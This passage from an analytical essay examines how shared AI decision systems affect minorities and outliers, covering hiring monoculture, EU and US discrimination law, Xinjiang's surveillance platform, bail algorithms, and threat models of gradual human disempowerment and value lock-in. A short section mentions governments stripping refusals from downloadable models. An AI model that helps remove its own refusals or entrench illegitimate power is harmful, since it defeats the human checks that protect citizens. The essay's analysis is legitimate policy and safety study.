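The person at the bottom of the list, whom 52 of 495 models accept, could apply to ten at random and still have about a one in three chance of being refused by all of them. The researchers also ran a version where applicants chose only among models linked to their real applications by shared applicants. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total refusal below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent. In reality, 84% of people applied to just one position that pymetrics screened.

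These findings come from one vendor with an unusual method, and other vendors' models, such as those that read CVs, may behave differently. The records cover only recommendations, but employers made the final choices. About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers also could not check whether the models picked good workers.

### Different people, or more people?

Hedden and Raghavan think the critics of monoculture are mostly wrong. Raghavan knows the case against monoculture, since he co-wrote the 2021 paper that started much of the debate.

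Their main reply is that the arithmetic about three offices doesn't work for jobs. With three independent employers, 999 of the 1,000 people get at least one offer, while with a shared system 900 do. But each person can take only one job, so if there are 900 jobs, 100 people go without under either arrangement. Independence only appears better because the comparison adds 99 jobs. A refusal by one employer also doesn't guarantee a refusal by the next, because once the first has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the shared list.

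So when all employers use the same system, they leave out roughly as many people as they would with separate rankings, but not the same people. With separate rankings, someone can miss out even if every employer ranks them second. On this view, the 4% in the hiring study lost their chance to other applicants who would otherwise have missed out.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared system is more likely than separate ones to shut out a whole minority group only under some assumptions about the algorithms, even though one biased algorithm is more likely than 90 biased ones. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, while separate ones may put different groups at the bottom, so that no group is excluded everywhere. If none of the algorithms is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but separate ones could do so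 by accident. They don't find either assumption clearly more realistic. The algorithms could also all be biased against the same group because they learned from similar records, in which case separate systems would help very little.

They also argue that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and fix, because the outcomes follow directly from one ranking. The hiring study partly supports this, since researchers could examine 156 employers at once only because one company held the records. Yet pymetrics's own researchers had earlier analyzed the totals and found nothing that would prompt a regulator to act.

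The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a system that always picks what looks best may permanently stop choosing a promising kind of applicant after a few unlucky results. It would then get no evidence that it was wrong, like the welfare agency that never finds out whether the people it refused were honest. If this happens to one system one time in five, it will happen to all three of three separate systems only once in 125. Unusual people are the most at risk. Even under a monoculture, some employers have to try people further down the list, because they can't all hire the top candidate. But in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, separate systems still chose better than an ordinary shared one. A shared system that pooled all the separate systems' information did better still, though they doubt that anyone could always build one in practice.

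### Benefits, permits and police stops

Hedden and Raghavan's reply relies on two facts about jobs: the number of jobs is roughly fixed, and each person takes only one. They acknowledge this, noting that several film festivals can give their prizes to the same actor, so a monoculture of juries probably would leave more actors without a prize. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work and do not discuss public benefits. Many decisions that an AI-run society would automate lack at least one of these two features.

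| Decision | Is the number fixed? | Only one per person? | Likely effect of a shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Roughly | Yes | Different people miss out |
| Places in rehabilitation | Yes | Yes | Different people miss out |
| State pensions | No | Yes | More people can miss out |
| Police stops | Roughly | No | The same people are stopped more often |

When the pension office wrongly refuses the sailor, the treasury keeps his money and no other pensioner receives it. The defence that someone else gains therefore fails for any benefit the law guarantees to everyone who qualifies. The defence is slightly stronger where the budget is capped, as with South Africa's grant, but only if the agency spends the savings on other applicants.

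There was only ever one pension office, but it employed many caseworkers. Suppose each caseworker wrongly refuses 10% of claimants. If they judge independently, a claimant who reapplies and gets a different caseworker has a 1% chance of two wrongful refusals. If both caseworkers run the same software on the same file, the chance stays at 10%. Real caseworkers follow the same rules and can see the earlier refusal, so reapplying never helped that much. Variation among caseworkers also had a drawback, because a person's income could depend on which one handled the claim.

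Visas are a mixed case. A person rejected by one country can apply to another, as a job applicant can try another employer, but would lose much of that second chance if both governments licensed the same risk model. A woman renewing the permit that lets her live with her husband has no such alternative.

With police stops, being selected is the harm, and it can happen to the same person every week. Imagine a force that makes 1,000 stops a year. Officers with different hunches might spread them over 800 people. A single system might send every patrol after the same 50 people, stopping each of them 20 times. Because 750 fewer people would be stopped, the force's statistics might look better. The 50 might be dangerous, or they might share a harmless trait that the system learned to treat as a warning sign.

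Competition, another safeguard in Hedden and Raghavan's argument, is also missing. If every employer uses the same algorithm, a rival can profit by finding good workers the algorithm overlooks. A pension office has no rival and earns nothing by discovering that it was wrong about the sailor.

Of their points, the one about auditing applies best to a single national system. Correcting that system corrects it for everybody, and a uniform mistake like Robodebt's gives its victims a reason to act together. But this only helps if outsiders can see the records. Bommasani and colleagues needed a contract with the vendor to see the records they studied, and they recommend that legislators consider making such access compulsory.

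### Three systems instead of one

A government could try to keep some variety. Creel favours adding randomness, so that different employers shortlist different people. This suits hiring better than pensions or tax bills, which shouldn't depend on chance. A government could also run several separately built systems on each claim and combine their results, which is a simple form of the pooling that Hedden and Raghavan discuss. If three systems each wrongly refuse 10% of eligible people and wrongly approve 5% of ineligible ones, and their errors are independent, a majority vote would wrongly refuse 2.8% of eligible people and wrongly approve about 0.7% of ineligible ones.

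| Rule | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people approved |
|---|---|---|
| One system decides | 10% | 5% |
| At least two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| One approval is enough | 0.1% | 14.3% |

The majority rule produces fewer wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful approvals than a single system. Accepting any one approval nearly eliminates wrongful refusals, but it adds enough wrongful approvals to raise public spending noticeably. If the three systems make exactly the same mistakes, however, the error rates in all three rows are 10% and 5%.

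Buying from three suppliers doesn't guarantee independent decisions. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models from different companies can reject the same individuals, especially when they share training data or an underlying model. Three ministries could hire three contractors and find that all of them had built their agents on the same language model. Even different language models may give similar answers.

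### Ninety-five per cent oak

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave every language model it tested the same 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Models from different families often produced very similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same question will always look somewhat alike because they share a topic. They found that 20 to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still passed the threshold that the earlier paper had used as a sign of convergence. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, but much less than the word "hivemind" suggests.

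Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the problem by asking for single words, which either match or don't. He gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers to the tree request. One word made up at least 80% of the answers in 28 of the 96 categories, and the models' answers were more uniform than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data. Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly chose the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments named other than ketchup were mustard. Answers varied more when the question had no obvious typical answer. Honesty, the most common answer for a virtue, made up only 23% of responses.

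Word frequency in the training text doesn't fully explain the models' preference for common answers. If they had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in writing, the top answer would have averaged 12% instead of 63%. Parikh also traced the shift towards common answers through three sets of openly published models. The largest step came when developers trained a model on examples of good replies. Later stages of training, which usually use preference ratings, changed little. So for one-word answers at least, averaging raters' preferences is probably not the main cause.

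It does no harm if every model names the oak when asked for a tree, but a default could also replace thousands of separate human choices. If 1,000 teachers each write a story about a family celebration, a few will write about Diwali or a Sami wedding because they grew up with those traditions. If 1,000 schools ask the same few models for the story, those versions could almost disappear, even though nobody decided to exclude them.

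That is conjecture, because Parikh's questions were in English and about things like trees and cheeses, and a model's preference for oak doesn't show how it would write about a funeral. His test also measures what models offer when nobody specifies anything, and a Sikh family in Norway that asks for a Sikh wedding speech may well get a good one. The risk is greater in texts that nobody thinks to customise, such as the example household in a tax leaflet or the list of ceremonies on a form for requesting leave.

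Small languages could also lose words. Parikh cites research showing that when developers train models on text from earlier models, the rare patterns disappear first. A language with a few thousand speakers has little written text. If agents wrote most of its official notices and schoolbooks, the next models would learn the language largely from those, and regional words that the first models rarely used might disappear.

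In Parikh's data, successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have moved closer to the common answers, but the latest generation of Claude models has moved away from them.

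## Would rights and appeals survive if the state no longer depended on its people?

A person misjudged by a shared system has no other office to try, so she has to rely on the law. Lawsuits helped to end several of the systems described earlier. But the governments that lost those cases needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, and some researchers argue that this need is a large part of why governments respect rights. If they are right, a state that could rely on AI for staff and revenue might stop honouring its laws without repealing them.

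### What European law forbids

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring, in which an AI system rates people on their behaviour or personality over time. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, the ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A housing office would break the ban if it used AI to score tenants and refused a woman a flat because of her library fines.

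The ban protects individuals as well as groups, so it covers the sailor with six flags as fully as it covers a religious minority. But the European Commission's *Recital 31* explains that it doesn't affect lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. If a pension office scores the sailor's claim using only his pension records, the data stay in their original context, so he would have to show that the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate. That is hard to do without knowing how the score works.

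The Act also bans using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. It still allows tools that support an officer who already has facts linking a person to a crime. None of the Act applies to systems that a government uses exclusively for national security, and a government that wanted to watch a minority would probably put its surveillance systems in that category.

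The Act imposes duties instead of a ban on AI systems used for most public decisions, such as those on benefits, school places and migration. Developers of these "high-risk" systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The duties for most such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, Europeans who are refused a benefit by software can invoke the ban on social scoring but not the duties written for ordinary cases.

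The amending law also gives developers a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should help auditors compare error rates between ethnic groups, but it won't do much for the sailor, since nobody would know to look for him.

### The person who checks the machine

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to face decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and national laws that authorise the automation and include safeguards, so a government can automate decisions about a benefit by passing such a law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read the right broadly, ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

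This right doesn't depend on belonging to any group either. Its value depends on whether a human reviewer would notice the mistake, and the research on that is mixed. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight. He also warned that a reviewer who catches little can make a faulty system look respectable. In a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions with AI advice followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

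But reviewers don't always defer to algorithms. In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no sign that people trusted an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that when a technical fault gave child-welfare staff in a Pennsylvania county some wrong risk scores, the staff overrode those scores more often than the correct ones. The staff also had other information, including what the caller had told them and the family's records.

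A reviewer who has only the file and the score will find it hard to disagree with the score, and an outlier's file is the hardest to interpret. The official reviewing the sailor's claim may never have seen one like it. AI may make it cheaper for the sailor to appeal, but the appeal will still need someone who understands it. The AI Act requires developers to design systems so that overseers stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on them, but this duty is among those now delayed.

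### Effect and intention in American law

American law has moved in the opposite direction from the AI Act. For decades, a practice could count as discrimination because of its effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. This doctrine, called disparate impact, suits algorithms well because they can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, as the hospital software did when it underrated how ill Black patients were.

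In April 2025 President Trump signed an order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2025). In December the Justice Department removed the concept from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes with federal money (McGuireWoods, *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI*, 2025). The Labor, Education and health departments did the same in July 2026, the health department without public comment, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports.

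Title VI matters most for an AI-run society because it covers state agencies and hospitals that take federal funds. The Supreme Court has held that individuals cannot sue under it for disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026), so only the government could enforce that standard. A hospital could now buy software like the product above without breaching the health department's Title VI rules, as long as nobody chose it to disadvantage Black patients. Other federal and state laws may still apply.

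Since July, US federal credit regulations have barred neutral criteria only if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disadvantaging people by a protected trait (National Law Review, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*, 2026). *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes a hypothetical company that finds that 90% of people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. A lender who used this combination to target people with dark skin would still break the US rule, but a lender whose model found the combination by itself, because it predicted late payment, probably would not.

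The administration argues that disparate impact ignores an employer's intent and pushes organisations to make decisions by race so that their totals look right. It can create that pressure. Former Democratic officials say the administration's order is unlawful and have warned employers not to rely on it. A former EEOC judge told HR Dive that disparate impact had appeared in most of the employment discrimination cases the agency pursued.

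Much of the law also survives. Workers can still sue, because disparate-impact liability for jobs comes from the statute. Home buyers can too, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling discussed in Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). But workers can't prove an effect that no employer has recorded, and the evidence may become harder to get. In October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a rule withdrawing most of its 1978 guidelines on testing job applicants, which include the four-fifths standard that researchers applied to the pymetrics models. A separate proposal would end employers' duty to keep data on applicants' race and sex, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

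### People on nobody's list

Even at its strongest, disparate impact law protected only listed groups. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe how Dutch car insurers charged some customers more because their house number included a letter, as in 4A or 20C. No discrimination law lists house numbers. If people in subdivided houses are poorer on average, the surcharge falls more heavily on poor people, but most of these laws don't list poverty either.

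Legislators can make the list of protected traits closed or open. A closed list, as in the EU's equality directives, protects only the traits it names. An open list, as in the European Convention on Human Rights, ends with a phrase such as "other status", so a court can add to it. An open list gives the customer in 4A a possible argument, but courts don't accept every difference as a "status", and a company can't tell in advance which ones they will accept. The sailor might persuade a court that working under six flags is a status, but he would first have to discover that the flags were the reason he was refused.

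People with criminal records show a third way, which doesn't depend on belonging to a group. A criminal record is not a protected trait in federal law, but from 2012 the EEOC recommended that employers consider each applicant's circumstances before rejecting them over a record. It withdrew that guidance in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Arrest and Conviction Records* (2026). Wisconsin law still requires a substantial link between the offence and the job. In the state's own examples, a drunk-driving conviction is a reason to reject a truck driver but probably not a cashier. This comes close to the right to be an exception, since the employer has to explain why the general rule fits the particular person.

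### The argument from dependence

The American changes took about eighteen months and needed no new statute, which shows that rights depend on the people who enforce them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what motivates those people to do so. Their argument also covers the economy and culture, but the part about states runs as follows.

1. States today do roughly what their people want, with many exceptions. Nothing in the nature of a state guarantees this.
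2. Two kinds of pressure keep them that way. People vote, sue and protest, and states also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need may matter more than the votes, but it is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without it.
3. If AI does the work, the need disappears, and votes and protests lose force as well.
4. Where a state already gains by treating people badly, AI lets it do so more effectively.
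5. The economy and culture won't reliably correct the state. If it taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them.
6. People could therefore lose their influence for good, and in the worst case the means to stay alive.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Governments would adopt AI because rival states do, because it costs less than clerks, and because it doesn't take bribes or build a power base of its own. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early results to look good, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, until hardly anyone understood the laws well enough to object to them.

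Their main evidence about money comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their people. Such states tend to be less answerable to citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, applies the same reasoning to strikes. Workers have power because stopping work is expensive for others, and they lose that power if production continues without them.

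### Needed and oppressed, unneeded and protected

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why democracies arose, which allows a partial test of the second premise. The evidence is weak that rulers gave in because they feared armed citizens. Countries with many guns are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who had 15.5 guns per 100 people, still needed NATO's air force to remove Gaddafi. There is stronger evidence that rulers gave in because they needed soldiers, since most European countries extended the vote around major wars. There is also some evidence that they gave in because they needed educated workers. Von Knebel concludes that automation threatens democracy, but warns that the evidence comes from few democracies over a short period, when many other things were changing.

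The history of minorities fits the premise less well. In 1860 the American South relied on nearly four million enslaved people, and the cotton they grew made up more than half of the country's exports. This dependence gave owners a reason to guard them more closely. The economist Evsey Domar suggested in 1970 that landlords imposed serfdom because labour was scarce and free peasants could have demanded more. So being needed helps people only if they can refuse to work, and a government can take that ability away from some and leave it to others.

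Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states which needed their people have committed atrocities. They claim that this need still set a limit, because a state that fails too many people eventually collapses. But that limit protects the population as a whole, not each group in it. In February 1943 the German government rounded up Jewish workers in Berlin's arms factories and deported most of them to their deaths, even though it was desperately short of labour.

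The Gulf monarchies fit the premise poorly in another way. Foreign workers do most of the work there but have few political rights, while citizens receive generous services even though the state hardly needs their taxes. Von Knebel expects that autocracies that provide for their citizens like this may be the most stable.

A state's need for its people has never done much to protect small groups. Suppose a government could earn $100 million a year by flooding a valley for a dam, and is held back only by the tax it would lose if the inhabitants left the country. Each inhabitant now pays $10,000 a year, so the lost tax would outweigh the gain only if more than 10,000 people lived there. If AI did most of the work and each paid $1,000, it would take more than 100,000 people.

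| People in the valley | Tax at stake today | Tax at stake if AI does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $20 million | $2 million |
| 50,000 | $500 million | $50 million |
| 1,000,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion |

Today the dam is worth building only if fewer than 10,000 people live there. After the change, that limit rises to 100,000. The group of 50,000 loses its protection, the group of a million keeps it, and the village of 2,000 never had any. The sailor is a group of one, so he had no bargaining power to lose to AI.

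Yet real governments often leave villages of 2,000 alone, so something else must protect them. They are protected partly by law, such as property rights and courts that officials are used to obeying, and partly by what other people believe. Pensioners are the largest example. No state needs them as workers or soldiers, but they vote, younger people expect to grow old, and most people think it would be wrong to let the old starve.

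A defender of the argument can reply that this protection depends on the majority's leverage. Courts can protect the village because the government would face trouble with everyone else if it ignored their rulings, and everyone else can make trouble because the state needs them. If the majority lost that leverage, minorities would lose this protection too. I find no case that settles this, and there may be none, because no state has yet stopped needing most of its people. Norway has earned large sums from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, but it was a democracy long before the oil and still taxes its workers.

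Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to argue for them. They doubt that limits on AI would last long, because a country that gave up some of AI's benefits would fall behind those that didn't. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

### When nobody can refuse an order

The premise about police and soldiers has stronger support than the one about taxes, because there are clear historical cases. On 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at a Berlin border crossing, opened the gate to a growing crowd without his superiors' permission. Automated enforcement would detect and punish breaches without a human official like Jäger who could refuse to act. The GreaterWrong essay proposes a useful way to measure the danger, by counting how many people must cooperate before a government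 can use force.

Human discretion has also harmed minorities. For decades, registrars in the American South used it to keep Black citizens from voting. Automation removes the chance that officials will behave better or worse than their orders require.

An AI system could also refuse orders. Anthropic's constitution for Claude notes that seizing power has always taken many hands, and asks the model to see itself as one of them and refuse to help with illegitimate attempts. But a government could train its own model to obey, or remove the refusals from one that anyone can download. AI refusals would also be less independent than soldiers' refusals, because copies of one model, given the same order, will probably all do the same thing.

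### Laws that people broke until they changed

Some minorities won acceptance partly by breaking the law. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, but the police caught only a small fraction of the men who broke this law. The rest could meet, form relationships and organise, and some of their friends and relatives learned that they knew a gay man. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argued in 2013 that perfect enforcement would have prevented this kind of change, because people can't come to accept something nobody has been able to try.

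Detection doesn't have to be perfect to have that effect. Suppose a sect of 1,000 people holds a forbidden ceremony every week, and each member has an independent 0.1% chance of being caught each time. After ten years, about 594 members have never been caught. If cameras raise the chance to 1%, that number falls to about five.

Ulysses Grant argued in his 1869 inaugural address that strict enforcement is the surest way to get a bad law repealed. This is plausible for speed limits, since most drivers would soon be angry, but less so for a ban on a small sect's ceremony, because the majority would never notice it being enforced. Lax enforcement can also harm minorities, since lynch mobs relied on it.

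Automated enforcement would catch innocent people too. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks 1,000 indicators, such as places visited and payments made, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, and so matches five on average. Matching 15 particular indicators by chance would be almost impossible, but the system counts any 15 matches, so it flags about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people.

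Suppose the police watch a minority of 50,000 more closely, so that its innocent members average ten matches instead of five. By the same formula, the system would flag about 4,170 of them and only 215 of the other 950,000. Raising the threshold to 20 matches would cut the minority's false alerts to about 170 and the majority's to almost none. The stricter rule would harm far fewer people but make the disparity larger. In Pollanen's model, then, doubling the average number of matches can make innocent people hundreds of times more likely to be flagged. The same could happen to an outlier without any prejudice, if their unusual habits happened to match more of the indicators. The model assumes that matches are independent and counts only innocent people, so it can't show whether such a system would be worth having.

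### Xinjiang

The best-documented case of a government using such a system against a minority is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officials used to communicate with the platform. The app collected details ranging from people's blood type to the colour of their car. It also listed people for officials to investigate and gave the reasons. These included using too much electricity, avoiding the neighbours, entering the house by the back door and having certain messaging software on a phone, nearly all of which were legal.

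According to the China Cables, leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, which the government calls vocational training centres, and placed 706 in criminal detention. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture and found that only about a tenth of the entries mentioned terrorism or extremism.

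The state had decided that these people's religion and customs were a threat, and it used the platform to help find them, so the harm did not come from a badly chosen average. Better data or a lower error rate would have made things worse for them, as it would for the office worker whose opinions are a crime. The rules that Human Rights Watch could see were fairly simple, so targeting people this way did not require advanced AI.

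The campaign in Xinjiang did require many people. The region advertised close to 100,000 security jobs in about a year, and officials visited homes, entered information into the app and ran the camps. Some refused. According to party documents that the New York Times published in 2019, a county official named Wang Yongzhi released more than 7,000 detainees, and the party then removed and prosecuted him. In 2017, the party opened more than 12,000 investigations into members in Xinjiang suspected of falling short in the campaign.

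The case therefore supports both sides. Refusals mattered enough for the party to punish them, and Wang's refusal freed thousands of people for a time. But the state's dependence on many officials did not stop the campaign, and its use of Uyghurs in labour programmes did not protect them either. With automated enforcement, the government would have needed fewer officials, so fewer could have refused.

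China says the campaign was a lawful response to terrorism and that everyone in the centres had "graduated" by the end of 2019. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. Most of the leaked files date from 2017 and 2018, so less is known about the platform after that. The government has closed or converted some of the camps, but many people are still serving long prison sentences.

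### Could a society's values stop changing?

Governments like this have usually ended or softened eventually, sometimes only because a ruler died and his successor wanted something else. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could, for the first time, make lock-in possible, meaning a state in which a society's values or institutions can no longer change. A ruler's instructions could outlive him in a system that doesn't age, that engineers can copy exactly, and that checks its copies against one another for errors. The argument concerns systems far more capable and reliable than today's, and assumes they would keep following the original instructions, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

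Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues describe a slower route that no ruler directs in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). A language model learns what people believe from their writing and repeats it to them. People take the answers as independent confirmation and write accordingly, and the next model learns from that writing. Over time, people become surer of what they already thought, even if it was false.

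An invented example shows why this could burden a minority more. On a scale from 0 to 100, 90% of a country rate their disapproval of a custom at 80, and the minority that practises it rate theirs at 10. An assistant reports the average, 73, and each year everyone moves a tenth of the way towards it. After ten years the majority is at about 75 and the minority at 51. The country is more united, but each member of the minority has moved nine times as far as each member of the majority.

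Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with simulations and with records of real conversations between people and GPT models. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of the conversations after new versions were released, as the hypothesis predicts. This is weak evidence for lock-in, because new versions can change how people use a chatbot without changing what they believe, and different people may have been using it before and after. A drop in diversity over some months also doesn't show that values can never change again.

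Lock-in could protect minorities if the right things were locked in. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its guarantee of human dignity, and its drafters had good reason to put that guarantee beyond a majority's reach. But sex between men was a crime in Germany at the time, and the constitutional court upheld that law in 1957. Parliament was later able to repeal it because the constitution fixed the guarantee but not how it was interpreted. An AI system that enforced the 1957 interpretation exactly would have protected the groups the drafters had in mind, but not groups that most people did not yet accept.

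## Could AI rule treat minorities and outliers better than human rule?

AI rule could be unfair and still be an improvement for people who differ from the norm, as long as it treated them better than human officials would. That would sometimes be easy, because human officials have treated such people badly. German judges upheld a ban on sex between men in 1957, and registrars in the United States kept Black Americans from voting.

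### Judges and bail

In *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, Jaya Ramji-Nogales and two colleagues found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Other human decisions more consistently disadvantage a particular group. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull estimated in 2022 that discrimination accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between New York City judges' pretrial release rates for white and Black defendants.

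The best-known test of whether an algorithm would do better also used New York's bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. The model used age, charge and criminal record, but not race. In their simulation, using it could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more failures. Without any constraint on race, a slightly larger share of the people jailed would have been Black or Hispanic than under the judges. When the researchers required equal release rates for all races, failures still fell by about 23%.

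Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done, but Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each get 100 defendants at random. The lenient one releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear in court, and the strict one releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. If the model then jailed the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and seven of those ten were among the 18, there would be 11 failures among the 80 people still released, three fewer than under the strict judge. The researchers can count these failures because the lenient judge released all 90.

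This method can't test whether it would be safe to release people whom even lenient judges jailed. The 41.9% figure depends on such people, and the researchers had to estimate how they would behave from how released defendants with similar records behaved. If the judges jailed them because of something missing from the file, the estimate is too optimistic. The gains are also simulated, and in a real court a judge could overrule the model.

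Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who overruled an algorithm's advice. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their departures from its advice were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of facts it didn't have. An outlier, such as a defendant with a good but unusual explanation, might therefore do better with one of these judges than with any algorithm, but defendants can't choose their judges.

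### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Making a model fairer may make it worse at predicting crime. Much of the debate about this trade-off concerns COMPAS, the risk score that the court consulted before sentencing Eric Loomis. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been wrongly rated as higher risk. Critics replied that equalising these error rates would mean releasing more people who go on to commit crimes.

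Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that the loss of accuracy attributed to fairness rules is largely an illusion. The records show whom the police arrested, not who committed crimes, so a model that fits them less closely may not be worse at predicting crime. In their analysis of the COMPAS data, common models increased the racial bias already in the records. Standard fairness rules reduced this bias without reducing what they consider the relevant kind of accuracy, and they report equivalent results for mortgage loans.

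Their argument also weakens part of the case for algorithms. If arrests are a poor measure of crime, they can't reliably show that a model outperforms a judge. The bail study is less vulnerable to this objection because its main outcome was a missed court date, which doesn't depend on where the police patrol. COMPAS is weak evidence for automation anyway, because its accuracy is around 65%, about the same as that of people with no expertise in criminal justice.

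### Correcting software and correcting officials

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on both the bail study and the hospital algorithm study, argued in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people, comparing two of his own projects. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with typically white names received 50% more replies. The experiment took months, and the researchers had no practical way to change the recruiters' behaviour. In the hospital study, the researchers found the bias using only records and statistics. The software's developer then confirmed it in data on 3.7 million patients and worked with them on a new target, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

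But the developer of the hospital software chose to cooperate, and nobody could have forced it to. ProPublica could examine COMPAS only because a Florida county released its scores under the state's public-records law, and even then the formula stayed secret. Even easy corrections can be delayed for a long time, as happened with the Dutch nationality indicator. So this argument works only where someone outside the agency can see the records and require a correction. Without such a person, a country might be better off with many inconsistent officials, some of whom would refuse to comply.

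### What it costs to look for an exception

Bureaucracies apply uniform rules partly because individual attention is expensive. Suppose an official's time costs $50 an hour, and in one case out of 200 the standard rule wrongly costs someone $3,000. Spending an hour on every case would cost $10,000 for each $3,000 mistake found, so a department trying to save money applies the rule to everyone and accepts the mistakes.

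Now suppose an AI agent reads every file for $1. It identifies only half of the true exceptions and refers four of the 200 cases to an official, who spends an hour on each.

| Who looks for exceptions | Cost per 200 cases | Exceptions found per 200 cases | Cost per exception found |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official reads every file | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |
| AI reads every file and refers four to an official | $400 | 0.5 | $800 |

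The AI misses half of the exceptions, but the search is now worth the money, and would be even if exceptions were rarer. The official's search costs $50 a file and is worthwhile only if more than one case in 60 is an exception, while the AI's costs $2 a file and is worthwhile if more than one in 750 is. A dollar is a plausible price for the AI's reading. In late 2025, several leading models charged between about $1 and $5 to read a million tokens (fragments of words), so a dollar would buy a few readings of a hundred-page file.

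AI agents that have time for every case can also gather facts missing from the file. An agent could ask each of the thousand physiotherapy patients a few questions about their recovery, and probably identify many of the 50 who needed extra sessions.

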